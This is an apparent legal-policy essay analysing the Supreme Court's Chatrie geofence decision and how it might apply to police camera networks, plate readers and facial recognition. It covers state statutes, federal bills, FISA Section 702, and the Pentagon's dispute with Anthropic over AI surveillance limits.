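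The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a search had occurred. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasons. Justices Thomas, Alito and Barrett dissented.

### Why two hours was enough

The government argued that the Fourth Amendment should not apply when police obtain only a few hours of location data, because such a short record reveals little about a person's life. Kagan replied that police who can choose the place and time can learn a great deal from two hours of data, such as who went to a particular clinic, a gun show or a political rally.

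Kagan also rejected the idea that an intrusion becomes a search only once it has gone far enough. An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still conducted a search. In *Katz*, the phone booth case, police recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, and that was still a search. Kagan added in a footnote that any fixed allowance would cause endless disputes. If officers could have six hours without a warrant, courts would have to decide whether they could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30, and whether state and federal investigators could each have six hours.

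Orin Kerr had raised much the same problems with the mosaic theory. Kagan avoided them by treating every police request for a phone's location history as a search, no matter how short a period it covered.

Kagan's main reason was the size of the database. Google held a record of each user's movements in public and in private, and police could decide afterwards which part they wanted. She called this "a virtual panopticon", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where guards could watch every inmate at any time. She wrote that being able to pick out the two useful hours made the tool more convenient for police but did little to limit their power. The majority therefore judged the search by everything police could have looked up.

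The government also cited *Knotts*, the beeper case. Kagan answered that the 1983 Court had limited its ruling to a "rudimentary" technology and left room for different rules if surveillance became more powerful. She added that *Knotts* concerned a car on public roads, whereas a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Cities with camera networks now rely on that second distinction.

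Chatrie's agreement to Google's terms did not change the result, because the third-party doctrine did not apply. Google had repeatedly urged users to turn on Location History, sometimes warning that their phones would not "work correctly" without it, and had not explained how often it would record their location. Kagan also pointed out that people used Location History as a kind of diary, for example to find a restaurant they had visited two weeks before.

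### What remains undecided, and Justice Jackson's warning

The Supreme Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether each of the three steps met the requirements of probable cause and particularity. Chatrie argues that even the first step amounted to a general warrant because, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains, Google had to search the records of all its Location History users to find 19 phones. He compared this to opening every safe deposit box in a bank because one might contain contraband. If the appeals court agrees, most reverse searches of large databases would be unlawful even with a warrant.

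Justice Jackson objected to steps two and three because the warrant gave no criteria for narrowing the list. She thought this gave officers a "roving commission" to collect more data without justifying it to a magistrate. For three of the nine people in the second step, the additional data showed trips to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital.

Her concern is even stronger for a camera network. An officer might search for men in red hats near a shop at nine o'clock, get 30 results and then decide which ones to follow home. The Virginia police made the same kind of choice between steps one and two. Google refused to hand over everything those officers first requested, but when police own the database, there is usually no outside company to refuse.

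### Justice Gorsuch's property theory

Gorsuch would abandon the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test. He wrote that the words do not appear in the Constitution and that nobody knows whether judges should ask what privacy people actually expect or what they ought to expect. He would return to the text, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and ask whether police had searched one of those.

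Gorsuch concluded that Location History was one of Chatrie's "effects", an eighteenth-century term for personal property. Google's agreement called the data "your" information. Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google had promised to keep others out. Virginia's computer crime law also treats data as property. Gorsuch reasoned that Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet. In his view, police searched that property when they made Google look through it, and again when they examined the results.

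Very little of this applies to police footage. A driver has no account with the city's plate reader system and usually cannot edit or delete its records. The city took the photograph with its own camera and stored it under its own contract. Footage from a shop or doorbell camera belongs to the shopkeeper or homeowner, so the person filmed has no better claim to it than the driver has to the city's photograph.

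State law could change this somewhat, because Gorsuch looks to statutes for evidence of who owns what. If a legislature gave residents the right to control and delete records of their movements, residents could at least argue that the records were theirs. Without such a law, a camera case would probably need all five justices in the majority, including Kagan.

Some commentators doubt the theory even for phones. On the blog TeachPrivacy (2026), the law professor Daniel Solove questioned whether people have the property rights that Gorsuch assumes. But the majority opinion borrows some of Gorsuch's reasoning when it describes Location History as the user's own, which makes the opinion a little harder to apply to cameras.

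### The dissents

Alito argued that the Court should not have taken the case, since Chatrie would almost certainly lose under the good-faith exception and Google had stopped storing the data on its own servers in 2025. He also argued that there had been no search. He imagined a customer who lets a travel agency keep a detailed record of his road trips. At least through the late 19th century, Alito wrote, that customer could not have objected if a grand jury had demanded the record.

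He then argued that *Carpenter* did not cover these facts even on its own terms. Police had obtained two hours of data, not a week or more. They had centred the search on a credit union, which is open to the public. Chatrie had also turned on Location History himself, whereas nobody can use a mobile phone without connecting to cell sites.

Alito also thought that legislatures should take the lead on new technology. He wrote that after *Katz* the Court had recognised that legislatures still had "primary responsibility" for regulating new investigative methods, and had been reluctant to add constitutional rules where they had set up a reasonable scheme. His example was a 2013 decision that upheld collecting DNA from people under arrest, partly because a state law limited what police could do with the samples. By that reasoning, Virginia's plate reader statute, with its 21-day limit and regular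 audits, is a reason for judges to hold back. The argument is weaker for real-time crime centres, which no legislature has regulated in most places.

Barrett joined that part of Alito's opinion. In a separate one-paragraph dissent, she wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in "public movements that he voluntarily disclosed to Google".

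The dissents give some support to people who object to cameras. Alito accepted that *Carpenter* requires a warrant for a week or more of sensitive location data that people had no choice about giving up. People don't choose to be recorded by street cameras, and he had voted in favor of Jones, whose car police had tracked. He complained that the majority's approach now depends only on whether a new technology makes it easy for police to find out where people have been. If he is right, that approach would cover a large camera network. But dissenting justices have reason to make a ruling sound broad, and Kagan worded her holding in terms of phone location records.

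### Ferguson's argument about video analytics

In *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, written before *Chatrie*, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson makes the most developed case for treating camera analysis as a search. His argument has two steps.

In the first, Ferguson argues that the old cases about cameras do not settle whether AI analysis is a search. He accepts that courts have rejected challenges to ordinary cameras for years. An officer in a control room who watches a man in a red shirt walk down Main Street is not conducting a search. But analytics software also labels the man and his clothes, records the time and his direction, and stores all of this so that an officer can find him on other cameras over the following weeks.

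Ferguson then responds to the usual reasons for saying that people have no privacy in public. People on a street know that others can see them, but they have not agreed to let a police computer sort them and keep the results for months. In earlier cases, courts asked what a human observer could notice, but no human observer can sort and record people this way. A single sighting may reveal nothing personal, but the system keeps all of them. At this stage, he claims only that whether people have privacy in public from this kind of analysis is an open question.

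In the second step he argues that *Jones* and *Carpenter* answer it. He finds seven features in the Court's digital cases that make a surveillance system a search:

- It tracks people's physical movements.
- It is so widespread that people can hardly avoid it.
- Police can use it on anyone, for any reason.
- It lets them search the past.
- It lets them combine scattered details into a picture of someone's life.
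- It threatens other freedoms, such as religion and political association.
- It gives police abilities that no human officer has.

He thinks citywide video analytics has all seven and reveals more than a phone does. GPS data showed where Jones's car stopped, but video would also have shown what he did there and who was with him.

Ferguson thinks his case is clearest when officers search recordings to trace someone's past movements, which live monitoring usually doesn't involve. An automatic alert about something unusual, such as movement in an empty park at night, is the least intrusive of these uses because it concerns one place at one moment and the criteria are set in advance. He still thinks all of these uses are searches, because the software has to examine everyone to find anyone. To show why automation should not excuse the police, he imagines a department that programs its system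 with the Supreme Court justices' license plates and gets an alert whenever a justice parks outside a chemotherapy centre.

He recognised that much depends on whether a court looks at the whole system or only at the result police obtained. In *Chatrie* the Court looked at the whole system, at least for phones, so this part of his argument is stronger now than when he made it.

Other parts of his argument are weaker. He inaccurately describes object recognition as a search through stored pictures, and without that description it is hard to see why software searches anyone just by labelling a hat as a hat. But looking up the stored labels later to find out where the hat went is still a search in the ordinary sense.

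Ferguson's conclusion also goes further than a warrant requirement. He argues that police need a warrant to query the records, but that by then they have already collected data on everybody, which no magistrate could have approved in advance. He compares this to police fitting a GPS device to every private car in case one of them becomes interesting. On this reasoning, police could not run the software on a citywide network at all. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* supports a result that strong, because private companies had gathered the data in both cases and the Court ruled only on police access to it. Someone could agree with Ferguson that queries need a warrant without accepting his argument about collection.

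Ferguson calls his thesis "bold and contestable", limits it to cities with hundreds or thousands of linked cameras, and says legislation would be preferable.

Ferguson also considers whether a court could find that the analysis is a search but not require a warrant. Judges allow guards to check every bag at a stadium because the purpose is public safety and the intrusion is small, and a city might defend its cameras on the same basis. He replies that a real-time crime centre exists largely to investigate crime and that the system tracks far more innocent people than suspects. This reply is convincing when a detective uses the system to trace a suspect, but less so when a system only looks for abandoned bags in a station.

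### Applying Chatrie to cameras

Much of Kagan's reasoning applies to a large camera network. After a crime, a detective can pick a place and time and see who was there, as police did with the geofence warrant. The cameras record everyone who passes, and a query takes seconds. People also have even less choice about being recorded than Google's users did. Drivers cannot turn off a plate reader, whereas the government told the Court that only about a third of Google account holders had turned on Location History.

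The comparison between *Chatrie* and camera networks is not perfect. Kagan wrote that Google's data let police look back over a "boundless" time, while Norfolk deletes most plate records after 21 days. Google also logged a phone about 720 times a day, while Norfolk's cameras took two or three photographs a day for each of the residents suing the city. A network can be too sparse to resemble a panopticon, and nothing in *Chatrie* indicates how dense it must be.

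The passage about public roads is a bigger obstacle. Kagan wrote that the location of the surveillance had been "crucial" to *Knotts*, and she did not overrule that case. A city can argue that *Knotts* still governs the roads and that *Chatrie* covers devices that follow people indoors. Flock made this argument in a statement quoted by The Record, calling phone history "categorically different" from plate recognition because it comes from a person's own device and shows continuous movement in public and private places. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court’s Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* adds that the opinion never mentions plate readers.

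*Jones* is the best answer to this. The tracker in that case was on a car, and Kagan herself wrote that five justices had found a search despite *Knotts*. Her list of sensitive destinations came from Sotomayor's opinion in *Jones*. A court therefore cannot say that movements on public roads are never private. It could still say that they become private only after long tracking, since the tracking in *Jones* lasted four weeks.

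*Jones* covers long tracking in public, and *Chatrie* covers short tracking by phone. No Supreme Court decision covers a short query about movements in public, such as where a grey van went on Tuesday evening, though police make such queries every day. To challenge one successfully, someone would have to persuade the Court to judge the camera database as a whole, as it did with Google's database. Soyfer, one of the lawyers for the Norfolk residents, reads *Chatrie* that way. He told The Record that the justices had considered everything the technology could do, not only how police had used it.

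The distinction between public and private places is also less clear for video than for plate readers. A plate reader beside a highway records only the highway. Systems such as Fusus can include businesses' cameras, some of which may be in lobbies, corridors or waiting rooms. If a query covers a hospital's waiting room as well as the street outside, the city can no longer say that the query concerns only public roads.

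Extending *Chatrie* to cameras would raise another difficulty, because Kagan wrote that the amount of information does not matter once the Fourth Amendment applies. Taken literally, that would make it a search to check a camera database for a single sighting of a stolen car. It might equally mean that if watching a house from the street for a minute is not a search, neither is watching it for a year.

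In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*, published on Dorf on Law, the law professor Matthew Tokson criticises this part of the opinion. He agrees that courts should ignore duration when police look back through stored records, because they can then search everybody's past. But he thinks duration should still count when police watch events as they happen. For example, an officer may photograph a house from the pavement, but filming it for months with a camera hidden on a utility pole should be treated differently.

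Tokson's distinction would work reasonably well for camera networks. Looking up even one record in the stored history would be a search. Watching a live feed, or comparing passing plates with a list of stolen cars, would become a search only if police targeted the same person or place for a long time. Officers would know which rule applied before they started. Police would dislike needing a warrant or an emergency to look up even one evening's movements.

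### How scholars read the ruling

Tokson takes the broadest view of *Chatrie*. He calls it a "massive victory for digital privacy" and thinks its reasoning about consent is likely to reach well beyond phones. People would no longer lose protection by doing something ordinary that they could in theory avoid, such as walking on a pavement that facial recognition cameras constantly monitor. This would remove one argument for the police, that people on the street have volunteered their movements, but it would not establish that those movements are private.

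Solove gives a similar reading on TeachPrivacy, where he concludes from the case that surveillance in public does not by itself end an expectation of privacy. He also expects the third-party doctrine to shrink until it rarely applies. It would not apply where data forms an exhaustive record of someone's life, where people need the service for daily life, or where they regard the data as their own. A dense camera network might meet the first test and, for people who have to drive, the second. It would fail the third, although that matters less when police own the cameras and no third party is involved.

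The Just Security analysis calls the decision "narrow and incremental". On this account, the Court mainly removed the seven-day threshold that *Carpenter* had left in place. It did not say whether police may buy location data from brokers, and it did not fully explain why phone locations are protected when bank records are not. A judge who reads *Chatrie* this way could easily decline to apply it to cameras.

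Kerr was surprised by how far the Court went. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion "expansive" and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home. If phones do have a special status, the ruling could be expansive but still of little use to someone filmed by a street camera.

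Other commentators have applied the case to cameras. Brown and Canon (2026) argue in *The Supreme Court has a message for Kentucky on surveillance* that Kentucky's new license plate camera law "already looks out of step with the Constitution".

Christy Lopez, a Georgetown law professor who used to work on police cases at the Justice Department, doubts that the victory will last. In *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (2026), she writes that trial judges will now work out the details, mostly when defendants ask them to exclude evidence. In each of those cases the police search will have found something incriminating, and the judge may consider only the defendant's privacy, not that of everyone else in the database. She expects judges to narrow the right gradually as a result.

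Lopez groups plate readers, facial recognition and AI tools that detect unusual activity with geofence warrants, because all of them examine everyone to find a few wrongdoers. She thinks courts will very likely let police keep using them to some extent in serious cases. Part of her evidence is that Google objected to 3,000 warrants as too broad, though judges had signed them, and police did not follow up on 2,500 of those. She concludes that legislatures will have to write the detailed rules, including which crimes are serious enough to justify such a search and how long police may keep the data.

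## The view that legislatures should set limits on each query

Like Lopez, many people who want limits on camera queries expect legislatures to write the detailed rules. A court can decide whether police needed a warrant for a past search, but a legislature can require a warrant for one kind of query and a supervisor's signature for another, set a deadline for deleting records, and impose duties on software suppliers. Several states have done some of this for facial recognition and plate readers. Congress has considered bills on police facial recognition since 2019 but has not passed one.

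### The case against an all-or-nothing warrant rule

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University School of Law that helps police forces write rules for new technology, filed a brief in *Chatrie* that supported neither side. The centre rejected both the argument from Chatrie's lawyers that no warrant could justify a search through every Google user's location history and the government's argument that no search had taken place.

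This view starts from a dilemma that the law professor Anthony Amsterdam described in 1974. If a court calls something a search, police normally need probable cause and a warrant, but if the court decides it is not a search, the Fourth Amendment imposes no limits on it. A judge who thinks a tool is valuable, but doubts that officers could show probable cause before using it, therefore has a reason to hold that using it isn't a search. As a result, a strict warrant rule can leave people with less protection than a flexible one.

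The Policing Project asked the Supreme Court to hold that police had searched Chatrie's data, and then to judge whether the search was reasonable without requiring a traditional warrant. Under this approach, police could meet the test by following a statute with adequate safeguards. The Court has accepted similar substitutes before. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), it let cities inspect housing under "area" warrants, which an official could issue based on the buildings' age or condition, without suspecting any particular tenant. It also relied partly on a state law's safeguards in *Maryland v. King* (2013), the DNA case that Alito cited in his *Chatrie* dissent.

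Those precedents do not fit a camera query well. The inspectors in *Camara* were looking for unsafe buildings, and in 2000 the Court struck down police checkpoints in Indianapolis because their main purpose was to find drugs. A detective who searches footage after a robbery is doing ordinary criminal investigation, for which the Court has usually required a warrant. The brief's closest example is *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), in which police stopped cars to ask about a fatal hit-and-run nearby, but those officers were looking for witnesses. The *Chatrie* majority agreed that a search had occurred and left its reasonableness to the lower court, so the rest of the proposal remains undecided.

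The brief also describes probable cause as potentially impossible to establish when police do not yet know whom they are looking for. That is too strong, because officers can show probable cause without naming a suspect, as Montana's law on face searches expects them to. The claim is more convincing when software looks for anomalies or predicts offences, since there may be no crime yet for an officer to describe.

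Wiretapping law is the brief's main evidence that courts can prompt good legislation. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges authorise eavesdropping without specifying the crime or the conversations. A year later, Congress passed Title III, which set the level of suspicion needed for a wiretap, limited how long it could last, and required agents to avoid recording irrelevant talk. No comparable law followed *Jones* or *Carpenter*. The Policing Project suspects that the Court made legislation seem less urgent by applying the ordinary warrant rule.

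A simpler explanation is that investigators who wanted to wiretap after *Berger* needed a new statute, so they had a reason to support one. Most American police can already query cameras without a statute, and a new law would only restrict them. If so, legislatures are more likely to act once courts have held that these queries are searches. Justice Alito also preferred legislation in his *Chatrie* dissent, but he would have found no search, which would have removed that pressure to legislate.

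### What a statute can add

Under the Policing Project's model law, the more intrusive a search is, the more suspicion police would need, from relevance to an investigation up to probable cause. Police could use the more intrusive tools only for serious crimes. They would need stronger grounds for data that might show someone inside a home, clinic, school or place of worship. They would also need other evidence before they unmasked or arrested anyone. If a search had several stages, a magistrate would have to approve each one, which would meet Justice Jackson's objection to the *Chatrie* warrant.

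A statute can also impose requirements that a judge deciding whether to admit a photograph at trial could not, including requirements on companies that are not parties to any criminal case. The Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* (2020) requires vendors to open their software to independent accuracy tests. If the tests show materially unfair differences between groups such as races or age bands, the vendor has ninety days to produce and carry out a plan to reduce them. An agency must also hold at least three community meetings and publish a report on the system at least ninety days before using it.

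A late version of Montana's bill, the *Facial Recognition for Government Use Act*, went further in restricting face data. It barred vendors with government contracts from selling a person's data without that person's authorisation, and from releasing it to a state or federal agency without a warrant or court order.

### Six state laws on face searches

The main difference between the state laws is whether a judge must approve the search. Montana requires a warrant for nearly every police face search in a criminal case, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. The warrant can cover a victim or witness as well as a suspect, so police can use it to identify a bystander.

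Massachusetts also requires police to get a judge's order, but they have to show less. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220* requires "specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable grounds to believe that the result would be relevant and material to an investigation. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court found a very similar standard too low for phone location records. If courts treat a face search as a Fourth Amendment search, an order under Section 220 may not be enough.

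Maine requires a higher level of suspicion but does not require a judge's approval. Under the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* (2021), police need probable cause to believe that the person in the image committed a serious crime. They send the request to the Bureau of Motor Vehicles, or to the State Police for searches of FBI or out-of-state photographs. Officers cannot run the search themselves, so a second agency is involved and the search is logged, but nobody independent has to agree that probable cause exists. The ACLU of Maine, which negotiated the text with the State Police, called the law the country's strongest statewide facial recognition law when it passed unanimously.

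One of Utah's two relevant laws covers photographs that government agencies hold, such as licence pictures. Justia's *Government use of facial recognition system with image database* (2025) sets out the written procedure. An officer must describe the crime and give facts showing a "fair probability" that the person is connected to it. This is the usual definition of probable cause, but a trained employee handles the request instead of a magistrate. A second trained person must agree with any match. The law also forbids using such systems for civil immigration violations.

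The Utah Legislature's *Public Surveillance Prohibition Amendments* (2024) added a warrant requirement for using biometric software to identify or locate people in live or stored surveillance data. The two laws overlap awkwardly, because a still from a shop camera could well count as surveillance data and so require a warrant, even if the officer then compares it with licence photographs. The Utah Motor Vehicle Enforcement Division's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2025) tells investigators to get a supervisor's approval and then follow the 2021 written procedure for comparisons with government databases.

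The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* limits face searches to a list of crimes, including violent crimes, trafficking, child abuse and stalking, and bans live facial recognition in criminal investigations. It generally requires no particular level of suspicion about the person in the picture, but police need reasonable suspicion before analysing an image of someone engaged in constitutionally protected activity, such as a protest.

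| State | What police must show | Who decides | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Probable cause, serious crime | Judge | Emergency, with a warrant within 24 hours; court order on relevance for missing or dead people |
| Utah, surveillance data | Grounds for a search warrant, plus a published policy | Judge | Schools, airports, courthouses and similar sites; documented threats of violence; ordinary warrant exceptions |
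| Utah, government photographs | Fair probability of a link to a felony, violent crime or threat to life | Trained staff | Dead, incapacitated or at-risk people |
| Washington | Grounds for a warrant, but only for live identification or tracking | Judge | Emergency; court order on relevance for missing or dead people |
| Massachusetts | Specific facts showing relevance | Judge | Emergency; dead people |
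| Maine | Probable cause, serious crime | No judge; another agency runs the search | Missing, endangered or dead people |
| Maryland | A crime on the list | Police | Missing, dead or incapacitated people |

Legislatures tend to add to the lists of crimes for which police may run face searches. The Maryland General Assembly's *Law Enforcement* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would allow them for burglary, car break-ins and even trespass, but only when the picture came from a camera on the outside of a home. Police could run a search on a burglar's face from a doorbell camera but not from the camera of the shop next door. The bill makes sense as a response to angry homeowners, but the privacy of the person in the picture does not depend on who owns the camera.

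In Massachusetts, very few searches have gone through the official channel. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts reported that the State Police received eight requests between September 2021 and September 2022, seven with court orders and one in an emergency. The court-order requirement may have discouraged weak requests, or officers may have sent requests to the motor vehicle registry or the FBI, which are not included in this count. The ACLU of Massachusetts thinks the law is too weak and blames Governor Charlie Baker for rejecting stricter provisions in 2020. In October 2025, a legislative committee backed a replacement, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025).

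### One robbery under three laws

Suppose a man robs a shop in the evening and the shop's camera records his face. The next morning a detective wants to know his name.

Robbery is a serious crime under Montana's statute, so she can apply for a warrant. Probable cause is easy to establish because the recording shows the man committing the crime. The judge will probably sign, and the warrant's main effect is to make her state under oath which image she is using and why. If the robber had taken a hostage, she could search first but would have to get a warrant within 24 hours.

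In Maryland, a police officer investigating a robbery can run a facial recognition search without anyone's permission, because robbery is a crime of violence. But she can compare the image only with licence photographs and mugshots, unless her department has an agreement with the owner of another database that covers how the owner collects its pictures. Someone with the required training must independently verify the result. She must not tell an eyewitness that software picked out the suspect before the witness looks at a line-up.

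She doesn't need a warrant in Washington either, because the law does not count a single attempt to recognise someone as ongoing surveillance, and she is not identifying him in real time. In all three states, a match alone cannot establish probable cause.

Suppose she then searches the city's stored video for his face to find out where he went. Washington requires a warrant for this, because she would be tracking one person's movements through historical records. Maryland's restriction on databases probably stops her unless the police have a suitable agreement.

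Montana appears to forbid searching stored footage for a face, even with a warrant. Its ban on continuous facial surveillance includes "scanning stored video footage to identify faces in the stored data", according to the Montana Legislature's *44-15-103. Definitions* (2025). A late version of the bill covered only "generalized" monitoring, but the current code omits that word, which makes it harder to argue that the law allows a search for one man.

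If she types "man in a green jacket carrying a white bag" instead, she might find the same man in the same footage, but none of the three laws applies because they all regulate the analysis of faces. Massachusetts explicitly excludes "the use of search terms to sort images in a database" from its definition of facial recognition. Its order requirement also covers only comparisons with still images, so it does not apply to a search for a face in video. Utah's 2024 act comes closest to covering her search, because it applies to software that identifies or locates people by their "physical attributes or manner". That could include the way someone walks, but not a jacket.

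The shop could also run its own facial recognition and give the detective a name. Massachusetts police may accept such evidence as long as no public official knowingly solicited it in breach of the order requirement. Maine also lets police use evidence from a face search if it relates to the investigation of a specific crime. These clauses mean police don't have to ignore a useful tip, but they also give police a reason to hope that shops will do the searching.

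### What happens when police break a statute

A breach of state law does not by itself violate the Fourth Amendment. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the Supreme Court held that evidence from a man's arrest was admissible even though state law allowed police only to issue him a summons. A defendant whose face police searched in breach of a statute may therefore have no remedy for the violation unless the statute provides one.

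Maine and Maryland exclude unlawfully obtained facial recognition evidence. Maryland's rule extends to anything police find by following up the match, though a judge can consider some of it at early stages of a case if an established exception to the exclusionary rule applies. Maine also requires police to delete unlawfully obtained face data when they discover it. In both states, people can ask a court to make the police comply, but neither law provides for damages. The Massachusetts section neither excludes evidence nor lets people sue. Washington requires police to tell defendants before trial that facial recognition was used, and judges to report each year on the surveillance warrants they granted or refused, but the chapter containing these rules does not let people sue.

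Montana is the exception. Under FindLaw's *Montana Title 44. Law Enforcement § 44-15-112. Penalty* (2024), a person can recover between $1,000 and $10,000 for each violation, or actual damages if they are higher, plus legal fees. The state's attorney general can also seek penalties. This helps people whom police search but never charge, for whom the exclusionary rule is useless. Illinois's biometric privacy act similarly lets people sue companies. But people can sue only if they know about the search. Defendants may find out before trial, but nobody tells the nine other people on a list of ten possible matches.

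These laws also mostly do not specify how long police may keep the results of a lawful search. Washington and Maryland leave that to each agency's policy. The omission matters less for face searches of driver's licence photographs than it would for plate readers, because the photographs do not show where anyone has been.

### Plate reader laws and the age of the data

Plate reader laws rely more on deletion. In New Hampshire, police can scan a passing plate and compare it with a list of wanted vehicles without a judge's approval, but they must erase the record within three minutes unless the plate led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or belonged to a vehicle in a wanted or missing person alert. Police cannot look up where a car was two weeks ago because the data no longer exists, so the question of requiring a warrant for past movements rarely arises.

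A deletion rule deprives detectives of the searches they value most. In New Hampshire, police who learn an hour after a shooting that the gunman drove a grey van cannot look up which grey vans passed their scanners, even with a warrant. In that respect a deletion rule is stricter than a warrant rule, even though it does not require anyone to approve a query.

Virginia combines its 21-day limit with the reasonable-suspicion rule and regular audits that Norfolk's lawyers stressed, but no judge reviews the queries. An officer who receives an alert must confirm the plate or find independent grounds before stopping the car. Deliberate misuse is a misdemeanour, which is a serious deterrent to an officer tempted to look up a former partner, provided that the audits catch false reasons for queries.

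An Illinois law that took effect in 2024 focuses instead on who receives the data. Police may not share license plate data with other jurisdictions that want it to enforce abortion restrictions or investigate someone's immigration status, and an out-of-state agency must promise in writing not to use the data for those purposes. The law set no general deadline for deleting data and required no warrant for an ordinary query. It relies heavily on the written promise because an Illinois department cannot easily check why an officer in another state ran a search.

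Other states allow longer periods. According to the Policing Project, Tennessee generally requires deletion after 90 days and Utah after nine months. Without a state limit, a city can keep the data for years. *Eyes on the Road* (Hart and Chen, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Marco Island, Florida, over records the city keeps for more than three years. Hart and Chen expect plate readers to spread and become more powerful if legislatures do nothing.

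A state can adopt both a short retention period and a warrant requirement, which protect against different risks. Norfolk's 21-day limit protects a driver from a search of last year's journeys, but any officer with a case number and a plausible reason can still search last week's. A warrant requirement would protect last week's journeys too, but without a retention limit, years of records would remain exposed to hackers or to a later legislature that changed the rule.

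### Bills in Congress

State laws generally cannot control federal agents, so a Montana warrant rule does not bind the FBI or immigration officers who use their own systems. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced the first major federal bill, the Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019. It would have required federal agents to get a court order based on probable cause to track an identified person in public with facial recognition for more than 72 hours. Each order could have lasted up to 30 days. The bill covered stored footage as well as live cameras.

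Washington adopted a similar definition a few months later but left out the 72-hour threshold, so officers there know from the start that tracking needs a warrant. Under the Senate bill, officers could have tracked someone's face for just under three days without one. Neither text requires a warrant for a single identification after the event, which is probably how detectives use facial recognition most.

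The Facial Recognition Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, was much stricter. It would have required police to get a warrant based on probable cause that the person had committed a serious violent felony. It also proposed regular audits and accuracy tests, and a right to sue. Congress passed neither bill. By then, some American cities had banned police use of facial recognition altogether.

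Another group of bills concerns data that agencies buy. Even when the government needs a warrant to demand a phone's location history from Google, it can sometimes buy similar information from a data broker without one. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from doing that. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

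The bill would have done little to limit camera surveillance. It applied mainly to records from a person's accounts and devices, whereas a plate reader company takes its own photographs from the roadside. To cover a police force that subscribes to a private plate database, Congress would have to add images and the location data companies extract from them.

### Warrants for searching foreign intelligence data

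Congress has argued for years about the closely related question of whether the government needs a warrant to search data it already holds lawfully. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This collection includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI agents can search it using an American's name or email address.

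Supporters of a warrant requirement say the original collection was lawful only because it targeted foreigners, so searching it for an American's information should need separate approval. The government replies that agents are only looking through files they already have. It adds that early queries often help agents warn the victims of hacking or foreign plots, at a stage when they could not show probable cause. Police make almost the same argument about leads from camera footage.

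In April 2024, a House amendment to require warrants for most of these queries failed in a 212–212 tie. Congress then extended the programme for two years with stricter internal rules. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must approve a query about an American, a more senior official must approve queries about politicians and journalists, and in most cases agents may not search solely for evidence of an ordinary crime. This resembles the graded system that the Policing Project favours, except that the FBI's own staff approve every query.

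Internal rules seem to affect how often agents search. The FBI made nearly three million queries about Americans in the year to November 2021, though a single hacking investigation accounted for more than half. Two years later, after the bureau had tightened its procedures, the figure was about 57,000. But the numbers do not show whether the remaining queries were justified. A future director could also relax any rule that Congress has not written into law.

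In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that searching the stored messages for information about an American was a separate Fourth Amendment event and normally required a warrant, even though the messages had been collected lawfully. The defendant still lost because the agents had acted in good faith. The opinion was made public in January 2025.

The comparison with cameras works better for timing than for privacy. If a query can be a separate event from collection in one database, it is hard to see why it could never be one in another. But the intelligence database contains private conversations, which the Constitution has protected since *Katz*, whereas much of the footage shows people in the street. A statute could consistently and reasonably require a warrant to search the messages and a supervisor's approval to search the footage, although a long reconstruction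 of one person's movements can reveal as much as many emails do.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the same gap in the law led to a commercial dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

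The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can assemble them into pictures of individual lives at very large scale. Amodei was right about the law on this point, because a promise to stay within the law does not prevent AI analysis of bought or stored data if no statute restricts it.

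A contract is a poor substitute for a statute here. The agency can turn to another supplier, the two parties can change the terms in private, and the people in the data cannot enforce them. Other suppliers may also now hesitate to demand limits on how the government uses their software, because courts have issued conflicting rulings on the government's treatment of Anthropic. In September 2026, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had held that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Pentagon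 case.

In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Defense Department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The bill would write into law a limit like the one Anthropic sought, so the department could not avoid it by switching suppliers. But it applies only to the military, so a city police force could still use the same model to search its camera footage.

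## The European Union's approach: data protection duties and prior authorisation

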